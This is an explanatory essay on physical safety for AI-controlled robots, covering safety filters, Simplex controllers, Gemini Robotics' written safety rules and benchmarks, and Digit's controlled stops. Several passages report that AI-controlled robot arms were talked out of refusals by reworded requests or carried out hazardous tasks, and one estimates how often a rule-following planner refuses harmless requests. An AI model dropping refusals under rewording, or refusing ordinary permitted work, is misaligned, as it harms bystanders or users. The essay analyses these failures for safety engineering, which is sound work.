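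At each control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the policy's original command. If the robot is half a metre from the person and the policy commands 1.0 metre per second towards them and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the person to 0.6 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the gap at half a metre may still close at only 0.6 metres per second. The robot therefore has to retreat at 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 metre per second or faster. At 0.2 metres, it has to retreat as fast as the person walks. Separation monitoring in a factory is less demanding, because the protective distance only has to be long enough for the arm to stop before the person arrives. An arm mounted on a bench or wheelchair cannot retreat far, and its elbow may swing into someone else as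 it retreats.

Sometimes no command satisfies the filter, as when two people approach the arm from opposite sides and moving away from one means moving towards the other. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot should do then. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a filter that logs the problem and carries out the policy's original command. The robot therefore loses the filter's protection when no safe command has been found. Stopping would usually be a better default, although even a stationary arm can be in the way.

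### When the camera misjudges the distance

The filter uses the measured distance, which may differ from the true one. If the camera overestimates the distance, the robot moves too fast and comes too close to the person. The table shows the effect of a constant error when the person stands still.

| Camera's overestimate | Speed allowed at a true distance of 0.5 m | How close the robot comes |
|---|---|---|
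| None | 0.6 m/s | 0.2 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.1 m |
| 0.2 m | 1.0 m/s | Almost touching |
| 0.3 m | 1.2 m/s | Contact at 0.2 m/s |

In every row the calculated margin stays positive, so the filter's own log would show no violation, even after the robot had hit someone.

Delay has a similar effect. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a distance measured from an image that old can be too large by most of the 20-centimetre minimum. Engineers can allow for this by subtracting the largest expected error from each measurement. If that error is 10 centimetres, the robot will stay at least 30 centimetres away whenever the measurement is correct, which may be too far to do anything useful.

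Agarwal and Raghunathan measured the effect of such errors in simulation. When the filter's model of an object was shifted by 5 centimetres, the filter still achieved 73 per cent of the reduction in collisions that it achieved without the error. When the object itself moved 5 centimetres but the model did not, the filter achieved only 28 per cent of that reduction.

### Filters behind a vision-language-action model

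Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS that works with an existing VLA without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS encloses those points in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and represents the robot's gripper as another. A control barrier function then keeps the two ellipsoids apart. This step takes about a third of a millisecond, so it hardly slows the robot down.

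The researchers also created SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 16 tabletop tasks with obstacles near the target object or in the robot's path. Without AEGIS, π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, avoided collisions in 17 per cent of 1,600 attempts. AEGIS raised this to 69 per cent. Task success also rose, from 58 to 68 per cent, partly because the robot less often knocked over objects that then hid or blocked its target.

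Collisions still occurred in 31 per cent of attempts. Hu and colleagues attribute them mainly to perception errors, in which the system picked the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place or underestimated its size. One processing step discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre to remove stray measurements, but it could also remove the handle of a mug. AEGIS guards only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit something.

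Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extended the protection to the whole arm and any object it holds. Their filter builds a three-dimensional map of all occupied space instead of singling out one obstacle. On SafeLIBERO, with revised scoring, it raised collision avoidance from 23 to 91 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for AEGIS. The figure dropped to 77 per cent when the researchers left the held object unprotected, a gap in protection that would matter if the arm were holding a fork.

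The more protective filter completed 56 per cent of tasks, against 68 per cent for AEGIS. The share of attempts that succeeded without a collision was about equal, at 52 and 54 per cent. In some failures, the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Near a person, a missed task is usually better than a collision, so the comparison favours the more protective filter, although a user who depends on the robot would still notice the missed tasks.

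### Training and filtering on the same tasks

A filter can stop collisions and still leave the robot unable to do its job. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* with a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. They trained π0.5 on three sets of human demonstrations and ran each version 20 times, with and without a filter based on AEGIS. The table gives the results for the sponge task.

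| Demonstrations used in training | No collision, without filter | No collision, with filter | Task done without collision, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly direct paths | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Several ways around an obstacle | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

With the first kind of training, the filter pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations had not covered, and the policy could not recover. It finished the task once in 20 runs, compared with six times when it was free to hit the obstacle. A different VLA, GR00T N1.5, finished eight of its 20 filtered runs. More varied demonstrations helped both models because they covered more positions.

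Training alone did not prevent collisions when the researchers changed the obstacles. Without the filter, the two better-trained policies avoided the obstacles in only 10 and 7 of 20 runs. With it, they again had no collisions. In this experiment, the training largely determined whether the arm could still finish its task.

Huang and colleagues did not directly test SafeVLA's approach, because they varied the demonstrations and did not penalise unsafe events. With familiar obstacles, the filtered arm had no collisions in 240 runs across both tasks and both models, but a true collision rate of about 1 per cent could still produce that result. The runs also tested only stationary obstacles.

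### A simple controller in reserve

A safety filter corrects individual commands, whereas the Simplex architecture switches from one controller to another when the first puts safety at risk. It has three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a decision module that monitors the robot and switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

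The capable controller can be a neural network that no one fully understands, because the safety case depends on the other two parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than verifying it. Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, works this way. Its backup controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

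The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still succeed. If an arm needs 15 centimetres to brake, switching with only 10 centimetres left is too late. Engineers therefore calculate the set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller can recover, and the capable controller may operate only inside that set. If their estimate is too cautious, the robot will switch more often than it needs to. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe this as the main restriction of Simplex. They note that safety filters have a different drawback, called chattering, in which the commands flip rapidly back and forth.

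Designers also have to decide when the capable controller may take over again. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out that in the traditional design it never regains control. That might suit a chemical plant, where an engineer can investigate, but if a robot stops halfway through pulling a sleeve onto someone's arm, that person needs it to continue or let go. Later versions return control to the capable controller once the system is safe and stable.

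*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to robot arms working near people. In each control cycle, the program plans the next short movement and adds a complete braking manoeuvre to the end. It then calculates everywhere the person could be by the time the arm has stopped, assuming that no part of their body moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. If the arm cannot reach the person, or can touch them only with too little energy to injure them, it carries out the movement. Otherwise it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

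The arm begins at rest and always has a verified way to stop, so each safe step is followed by another safe step. The proof requires measuring the person's position within known limits on error and delay. The researchers used a motion-tracking system to do this. A home robot would probably have to rely on its own cameras, and furniture, blankets or the robot's arm may block their view.

### What a guarantee covers

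Hu and colleagues write that AEGIS offers "theoretical guarantees". They prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle, the measured points are accurate and the ellipsoids completely enclose both objects. The collisions in the benchmark either happened when these assumptions failed or involved parts of the arm that the theorem does not cover, so they do not disprove it.

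A guarantee of this kind covers only the parts of the robot that are modelled. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulations with stationary objects, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced collisions from 31 to 25 per cent of attempts, but the elbow and upper arm remained unguarded. The guarantee also requires an adequate model of the person. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter measures an object's shape once, at the start, and then tracks only its centre. If someone started with folded arms and then reached out, their hand could leave the protected region.

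The guarantee also depends on measuring the distance accurately and to the right object. In six of 624 simulated attempts, the vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, so Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter guarded a different object. Even with exact positions and shapes, the robot disturbed the hazard in 18 per cent of attempts in that test, so better cameras alone would not have made the filter reliable.

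Finally, the motors have to be able to carry out the filter's commands. The simple barrier function above treats the robot's speed as if it could change instantly. Suppose the robot is approaching at the permitted 0.6 metres per second when a person half a metre away lunges towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The filter immediately commands a retreat at 1.0 metre per second. An arm that can change its speed by 3.3 metres per second each second, like the factory arm in the earlier example, would need almost half a second to reach that speed. The person would hit it after about 0.3 seconds, with the gap still closing at 1.2 metres per second. More elaborate barrier functions can take acceleration into account, but they have to slow the robot much earlier.

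The guarantee holds only under these conditions, but it is still useful because engineers can check each of them. They can measure a camera's error and delay, confirm that a model encloses the arm, and test how quickly the motors respond. The filter would still have no performance level, because these experiments measure collisions per attempt rather than dangerous failures per hour.

The filter's sensing should also be independent of the policy. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) locates hazards using the VLA policy's own attention, the internal weights that mark which parts of an image matter most. This avoids running a second vision system, but the filter may also miss an object that the policy overlooks.

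### Real arms and real people

Apart from Huang and colleagues' experiment, the collision figures above come from simulation, and the robots were avoiding household objects. Zhang and colleagues ran their safety-trained policy on a real two-armed robot that picked up objects, and Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on two tasks with a real arm. Both teams offer videos as evidence but don't report how many attempts succeeded or failed. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's test on a small real arm, with a hazard that someone moved by hand, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

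Wilkinson and colleagues ran the test closest to conditions in a home. Their arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The calculated safety margin stayed positive throughout, and the arm resumed its task whenever the space cleared. This was a single demonstration, with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras around the arm, and they acknowledge that the sensing or the motors would be too slow to handle a fast enough obstacle.

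In industry, the new methods work alongside older safeguards. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a neural network that uses three-dimensional scans to predict where a collision could happen, then slows or stops the arm. The robot also keeps its built-in collision stop, so some protection remains if the network misses a person.

All these filters are harder to use when the robot is supposed to touch someone. Wilkinson and colleagues had to delete the banana and the bowl from their map of obstacles because the filter would otherwise have kept the gripper away from them. Doing the same with a person's face would remove the protection where the person needs it most. A designer could instead keep the distance rule and set the minimum distance slightly below zero. With a minimum of −2 centimetres and a gain of 2, the robot would make contact at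 no more than 0.04 metres per second. But if the camera overestimated the distance by 5 centimetres, the contact speed could reach 0.14 metres per second, slightly above the 0.13 limit calculated earlier for the face.

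## Gemini Robotics: safety rules a robot reads and reasons about

A safety filter can slow a robot's hand near someone's face, but it sets the same speed limit whether the cup in the hand holds cold water or boiling tea. Preventing a scald requires semantic safety, which deals with harm that depends on what things are and mean, rather than on speed or force alone.

Google DeepMind has tried to provide this kind of safety in Gemini Robotics, its family of models for controlling robots. Developers can write safety rules in ordinary language, and a model takes these rules and the robot's camera images as input and infers what the rules require.

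### One model plans, another moves

In Gemini Robotics, an embodied reasoning (ER) model watches video, talks to people and plans the task, while a VLA turns each step into movement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the planner released in July 2026 as a "high-level brain" that can hand the movement to any VLA. Developers declare the VLA and other functions, such as walking to a given place, as tools, and ER 2 calls them much as a chatbot calls a search engine. In one demonstration, ER 2 fetched a snack by calling the navigation and arm functions of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot.

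Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a smaller VLA that runs on the robot, recommends low-level controllers, separate from the model, to avoid collisions, keep the robot balanced and limit force. It also recommends safety functions specific to the hardware. The table shows this arrangement for the request for tea.

| Part | What it works from | What it produces | Harm it could prevent |
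|---|---|---|---|
| ER model | Video, speech, written rules | Calls to tools | Offering boiling tea to a child |
| VLA | Images, a short instruction, joint positions | Arm and hand movements | Tipping the cup, if its training covered this |
| Low-level controllers | Positions, speeds, forces | Motor commands | Hitting the table or pressing too hard |
| Hardware safety functions | Dedicated sensors and circuits | A stop | Moving beyond a fixed limit |

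Suppose a developer adds the sentence "Never carry a hot drink over a person" to ER 2's system instructions, the text that the model receives with every request. Only ER 2 receives this rule. It can follow the rule by declining to call the VLA, by choosing a safer place for the cup, or by watching the movement and calling a stop. But the VLA may receive only "put the cup on the tray", and it chooses the path itself. If that path crosses the user's lap at a normal speed, the low-level controllers would not stop the movement.

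The planner's own decisions therefore determine whether the rule is enforced. The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes this as a multi-layered mechanism that works through "explicit reasoning about safety violations". The smaller VLA could not take over this job because it outputs only a series of numbers for the robot's joints. Google DeepMind notes that this avoids the usual risks of generated text, but it leaves the VLA unable to refuse in words or ask a question.

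Engineers can make some written rules more precise by translating them into formulas. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a method called SAFE-SMART that converts requirements into signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that have to hold over time, and checks recorded robot movements against them. A rule against moving faster than 0.25 metres per second within a metre of a person would become:

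always (d < 1 → v ≤ 0.25)

Here d is the distance to the person in metres, v is the robot's speed in metres per second, and the arrow means "if the first part is true, the second must be too". A short program can check this rule at every instant. The tea rule can be written in the same form, as "always (the cup is hot → the cup is not above a person)", but something still has to determine whether the cup is hot.

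### A constitution drawn from hospital reports

A robot constitution is a list of written rules that a model uses to judge what a robot should do. The idea comes from Constitutional AI, which steers language models by having them assess behaviour against stated principles.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated such rules automatically from real-world data. To test the rules, they also built the first ASIMOV benchmark, which contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. Its name recalls Isaac Asimov, whose science fiction gave robots three laws of conduct. The researchers used text and image generators to turn photographs of real scenes and hospital reports of human injuries into situations a robot might face. For example, a report of a toddler pulling a hot drink off a table could become a question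 about whether a robot should leave a full mug at the table's edge.

Hospital reports are a sensible starting point because they record accidents that programmers might never imagine. But most of the injuries didn't involve robots, so the reports contain little about fingers caught in a gripper or an arm that restarts unexpectedly. They also leave out near misses and injuries that people treated at home.

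The highest alignment rate, 84.3 per cent, came from a model using a generated constitution. The alignment rate is the share of cases in which the model's judgement agreed with the benchmark's answer. Models using constitutions written by people scored lower, as did models with no constitution.

Rules generated from data resembling the test questions have an advantage over rules someone wrote without seeing such data, so the result does not show that people write bad safety rules. The figure is also the highest of several, and the best score among many attempts on one test tends to overstate performance a little.

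An overall rate of agreement combines two different errors, allowing something dangerous and forbidding something harmless. Suppose a household robot receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and its model judges both kinds correctly 84.3 per cent of the time. It would carry out about 2 of the dangerous requests and refuse the other 8, along with about 155 harmless ones, so 95 per cent of its refusals would be unnecessary. Unnecessary refusals are the semantic-safety equivalent of nuisance stops, and a user who kept getting them would have a strong reason to delete the rule.

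Sermanet and colleagues argue that constitutions are an ideal way to govern robots because people can read and change them. This is an advantage over the internal values of a neural network. But a model may interpret the same rule differently in a dark room or after an update, while a computer executes a line of code exactly. An engineer who corrects a rule's wording therefore has to test the robot again to check whether its behaviour has changed as intended.

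The benchmark also tests only high-level decisions, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* points out. A robot could correctly decide to put the mug in the middle of the table and then knock it over on the way.

### Recognising danger in time

A robot needs to recognise a danger in time to prevent an accident. For ASIMOV-2.0, the benchmark's second version, DeepMind's researchers turned injury reports and operating limits into realistic images and videos of scenes changing from safe to unsafe. According to *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, they used these to test whether leading models could perceive a risk, reason about it and trigger an intervention.

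Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* gives an example in which Gemini Robotics 1.5 analysed a video of a child near an electrical outlet. The model identified electric shock as the risk and put the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds into the video. A robot would have to start responding well before then. If it began analysing the scene as soon as the video started, took a second to do so and then moved at 1 metre per second, it could reach the child in time only from 2.5 metres away or less.

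Hansen and Xu also report a more general test of the newer model's timing, in which ER 2 had to find the exact moment when something happens in a video. It scored 91.3 per cent for accuracy, and its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. One of their examples is knowing when to stop pouring coffee. At 60 millilitres per second, an error of 0.96 seconds amounts to 58 millilitres, about a quarter of a small mug. That error is harmless if the robot stops early, but if it stops late, hot coffee could spill onto someone's hand.

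ER 2 also had to sort video frames into five levels of progress through a task, from just begun to nearly complete, and it chose the right level 57.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 20 per cent if all levels were equally common. Many of the mistakes may have been between neighbouring levels, but even a small mistake could matter if a planner took a half-closed lid for a closed one and the robot carried the tea with the lid partly open.

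ASIMOV-2.0 also covers limits specific to a particular robot. The researchers trained models to reason about such limits when they appear in the system instructions, and obtained the best results so far on tests of obeying them. If the instructions limit an arm to 2 kilograms, a kettle that weighs 1 kilogram empty and holds 1.5 litres of water is too heavy when full but not when half full, so the model has to estimate how much water is inside. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* describes a model that considers objects' sizes and weights when someone asks it to point at anything the robot can pick up. A torque sensor measures weight far more reliably, but only after the arm has started to lift.

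Limits of this kind matter more when robots share what they learn, because a movement learned on one robot may be used by another that is heavier, stronger or nearer to people. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a Franka robot and Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, could do tasks that had been demonstrated in training only on the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot.

The trained models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an engineer can check whether it mentions the water in the kettle. This is useful after an accident, although the written reasoning may not include everything that determined the action.

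### Judgement during a running task

In July 2026, DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark with Gemini Robotics 2. It tests a planner's most important ability, deciding whether to call a tool, which questions about images and videos do not test. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it covers monitoring the surroundings.

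DeepMind reports the scores in a separate safety technical report. Its launch announcements compare the models on other tests, in which ER 2 did better than both its predecessor ER 1.6 and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

Testing whole tasks matters because small error rates build up, so a good score on single questions can be a poor guide to how a long task will go. Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A planner that made 300 decisions, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, would have a 26 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. Most such mistakes would be harmless, such as taking the wrong spoon.

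A planner needs to ask for help often enough to avoid taking risks, but not so often that it exhausts the people who live with it. A factory robot can ask a supervisor, but in a flat where a disabled person lives alone, the only person available may be the one who wanted the robot to deal with the problem.

The next release, the VLA of November 2026, mainly improved movement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. According to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying bows on gift boxes. Success rates were 30 to 100 per cent higher than the baseline, depending on the task, and the robots finished 20 to 30 per cent sooner. If part of that gain comes from faster arms, it also increases the danger. In the simple collision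 model for factory arms, impact force is proportional to speed, so an arm moving 30 per cent faster hits with 30 per cent more force.

Apollo 2 humanoids also sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. An ER model tracked the job, and version 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, and a success rate doesn't show whether the failures were dropped brackets or something more serious.

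The main new safety test was ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which contains hundreds of prompts that disguise a harmful request as a normal one. ER 2 resisted 82 per cent of them. Less than four months later, the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent. The higher score is for Argon, not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, which was released at the same time.

The benchmark is open source, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), so other developers can test their own models on it. They can also train on the published prompts, which would raise a model's score without necessarily making it harder to trick, because attackers can write new prompts.

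### Halting for a passer-by

The planner acts most like a physical interlock when people come close. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. Parada explains that the model triggers "safety tool calls" to bring the robot to a safe stop. Each step in this process can fail in a different way.

| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
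| A camera captures the person | A door or the robot's own arm blocks the view |
| The video reaches ER 2 | The connection is slow or drops out |
| ER 2 recognises the approach and calls the stop function | It misses the person or responds too late |
| The robot's controller stops the motion | The controller has a fault, or the robot needs time to stop |

Standard safety engineering covers only the last step well. Developers use ER 2 through Google's online interface, while a VLA may run on the robot itself, so if the connection failed, the robot could keep moving with no system checking for people. A developer could guard against this by making the robot's controller require a fresh "all clear" every half second and stop whenever one failed to arrive. A lost connection would then cause a nuisance stop, but a planner that failed to detect someone would still send the all clear.

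Neither launch announcement gives a reaction time for halting. Under the earlier assumptions for a factory arm, a planner that took half a second to react would need a gap of 1.93 metres between the robot and a person, before allowances for measurement errors. A robot that needed that much space would rarely move in a small kitchen while its owner was there.

Deciding when to resume takes more care than deciding when to stop, because someone who has seen the robot stop may assume it will stay still. They may reach past it or crouch behind the worktop to pick something up. If the planner then classifies the area as clear, the arm will start moving next to them.

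When DeepMind described similar halting in version 1.5, it called the feature part of its ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The announcements for version 2 are worded more confidently. Parada calls the ability to stop for people a key requirement in collaborative safety standards. The standards do require that behaviour, but they also require it to be reliable, by default to performance level d for a protective stop, and neither announcement gives a performance level for ER 2.

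The models' halting has improved on benchmarks, but DeepMind has not widened the permitted uses to match. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), published the same day as the announcements, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A robot that has to halt to avoid hurting passers-by seems to fit that description. There is still no basis for using the models' halting as a robot's protective stop.

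A high detection rate alone would not be enough to meet level d. If people approached the robot ten times an hour, the planner could miss at most one approach in 10 million.

### What a laser scanner cannot detect

The best argument for a reasoning layer is that many household dangers don't trigger any other safeguard. For example, a laser scanner can measure the distance to a child but can't detect what the child is about to touch.

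A planner can use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a mug is hot. It may see steam, or it may have filled the mug from a kettle a minute earlier. ER 2 can read thermometers and digital displays, so it could check a kettle that shows its temperature. It can also ask the user, which no interlock can do. The planner may still lack evidence. Hot tea in a closed travel mug gives off little steam, and if someone else made it, the planner has no record of filling the mug from a kettle.

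A physical stop also wouldn't protect the child near the socket, because the robot isn't the source of the danger. A robot that recognised the danger could call a parent or move between the child and the socket. Calling a parent would usually be the better first response, because moving towards a child has its own risks.

Semantic judgement can also keep the robot out of situations where it would need its safety stop. If the planner rejects a request to carry a knife through a crowded room, nobody there has to rely on the arm's brakes for protection from the knife. ISO 12100 ranks removing a hazard above guarding against it, and a good planning decision has some of the same effect as removing the hazard. However, the planner has to make the right decision each time, whereas blunting the knife would be a lasting change.

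### Barez's argument for safety that does not rely on the model

Experiments on other robots suggest that refusals can be weak. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark from the group Robocurve. The researchers let three AI models control pairs of real robot arms and asked them to do five hazardous tasks. In 300 trials, the researchers recorded 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. If the researchers divided the trials evenly, they gave each model each task 20 times, so that model refused the task every time and the other 280 trials produced only two explicit refusals.

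RoboHarm did not test a Gemini model, and the models it did test controlled the arms directly. A planner with safety rules in its instructions might do better. The results are still worrying because the models consistently refused only one of the dangerous tasks.

Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, and his colleagues got a range of AI-controlled robots to drop their refusals by changing only the wording of the requests. In *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), Barez concludes more broadly that engineers should separate a robot's safety from its AI model's decisions. He calls for safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake for when the model fails.

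Barez gives two main reasons besides the ease of tricking the models. One is that nobody can test a household robot as thoroughly as a machine in a predictable setting. Self-driving cars follow traffic laws on mapped roads, and developers can simulate millions of hours of driving. A kitchen or hospital room has no comparable rules, and a factory test can't establish what a model will do with an object it has never encountered.

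Barez's other reason is that the safety of a movement depends on its context. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb whoever asks, but a robot pouring from a kettle makes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a list of forbidden movements cannot make it safe. Barez thinks current models are poor at making such physical judgements in real time, and an error may be irreversible.

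The argument about testing is strong because engineers can verify an independent layer without predicting what the model will command, as in the Simplex architecture.

The kettle example is harder to reconcile with Barez's proposed remedy. A zone around the child would keep the arm from hitting them, but a kettle held outside the zone could still splash them. A zone large enough to prevent this would be excessive for a robot holding a sponge. The safeguard would therefore need to identify the kettle, which requires the kind of judgement Barez doesn't want to rely on. His example suggests that models shouldn't be the only protection, but it also shows that a robot without a model would miss serious hazards.

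A zone still depends on the AI being right if the robot locates people with the same cameras and network it uses to plan its actions. A zone also cannot protect someone the robot has to wash or feed.

Barez also asks who is to blame when an AI-powered robot injures someone. The candidates include the user, the maker of the robot's body and the company that trained the model. He argues that until regulators decide, commercial pressure will favour quick releases over careful engineering. DeepMind says in its terms that it has not tested its models on every make of robot and that users are responsible for using them safely.

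### Layers that miss different things

DeepMind's position is closer to Barez's than the dispute over refusals might suggest. It compares its safety framework to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, each with holes, and groups the safeguards into semantic, physical and operational ones. By recommending separate controllers and hardware safety functions, DeepMind accepts that the model will sometimes be wrong.

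The remaining disagreement is about how much to rely on the semantic layer for safety. A developer who has seen ER 2 stop for people might leave out a laser scanner to save money. Barez's rule would forbid this, and so would a careful reading of DeepMind's model card, but the launch announcements make it more tempting.

The cheese comparison also works only if the safeguards miss different dangers. Suppose the planner misses one in ten dangerous approaches and a separate safeguard misses one in a thousand. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss the same approach once in 10,000. If both use the same camera and fail in poor light, they could fail together as often as once in a thousand, and the planner would add almost no protection.

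For the boiling tea, most of the layers of protection are missing, because the speed and force limits do not respond to heat. A developer could add one by fitting a temperature sensor to the gripper. On an arm mounted on a wheelchair, the user's lap stays in roughly the same place relative to the arm's base, so a simple safety circuit could block the arm from crossing a fixed boundary while it holds anything hotter than about 50 degrees Celsius. The circuit would work regardless of the planner's output or the wording of the request. The sensor would not detect hot tea in an insulated mug, because the outside stays cool, but a planner that had seen someone fill the mug from a kettle could still keep it away from the user's lap.

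## A walking robot that must not simply switch off

Most of the machines described so far become safer when they lose power. The saw blade and the radiation beam stop, and a spring brake holds the factory arm still. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls over without power.

Digit is a two-legged robot that carries bins and parts in factories and warehouses. Its maker, Agility Robotics of Salem, Oregon, wants it to work near people without a fence. That requires a safe state other than "power off", and a way to detect people without reacting to every shelf. Agility is building a neural network into the safety function itself to handle the detection.

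### What a fall can do

Digit 5, announced in September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). The table shows how fast the top of the robot would be moving when it reached a person, assuming the robot fell from nearly upright like a rigid, uniform pole.

| Person's distance from the robot's feet | Height of the impact | Speed of the impact |
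|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 1.6 m | 2.7 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 1.3 m | 3.9 m/s |
| 1.6 m | 0.9 m | 5.2 m/s |
| 1.8 m | Floor | 7.3 m/s |

An impact 1.3 metres above the floor would hit a standing adult in the chest or a wheelchair user in the head. If the robot is treated as a falling pole, its tip has an effective mass of 43 kilograms. Under the collision model for factory arms, the speed limit for that mass against the chest is about 0.4 metres per second, and the falling robot would be moving at about ten times that speed. These figures are rough, because the robot's knees would probably fold when the power went and it would partly drop rather than topple. It could fall in any direction, so about 10 square metres of floor would have to stay clear.

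Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that a category 0 stop, which cuts power at once, can make a walking humanoid more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Nathan Bivans, who wrote it, is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety equipment and works with Agility, so he has an interest in selling alternatives. But his argument is physically sound, because a walking humanoid needs power to balance and can fall without it.

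### From a remote button to an onboard controller

According to Agility Robotics' own account, *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell when communication between the two failed.

Treating a lost signal as a command to stop is normally good practice. Current flows constantly through a wired emergency stop, so a broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button. On an arm bolted to the floor, a bad connection interrupts production for a few minutes, but on a heavy walking robot it can cause a fall when nobody was in danger before the stop.

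Agility then put the safety controller inside the robot, using a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt without falling before the motors lose power, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. A lost connection now triggers this stop instead of making Digit fall. By July 2025 the PLC provided safety functions that met performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025).

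A controlled stop is harder to guarantee for a walking robot than for one fixed to a bench. The PLC can command the stop and cut the power at the end, but some program has to keep the robot balanced in between. If that program has malfunctioned, the robot may fall anyway. Performance level d describes how rarely the safety functions fail, so it doesn't measure how often the robot stays upright during a stop unless balancing is one of those functions.

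Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit it has deployed works inside a fenced area. Fences take up a lot of floor space. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, as saying that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

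### Step aside, stand still or sit down

Digit 5 is supposed to work near people without walls separating them. Agility's press release says the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). In the launch video, it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). It also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves.

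These responses leave the robot in quite different conditions.

| Response | Leg motors | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Steps aside | On, walking | It may step towards someone else or stumble |
| Stands still | On, balancing | A fault or a hard push can still bring it down |
| Sits or kneels | Can switch off once it is down | It needs time to get there and then blocks the way |

Digit comes close to the safe state of a factory arm only when it is sitting. On the floor it has little distance to fall, so its motors can lose power without much harm. Standing still resembles a category 2 stop, in which the machine depends on its motors to hold its position, although it looks just as safe to a passer-by.

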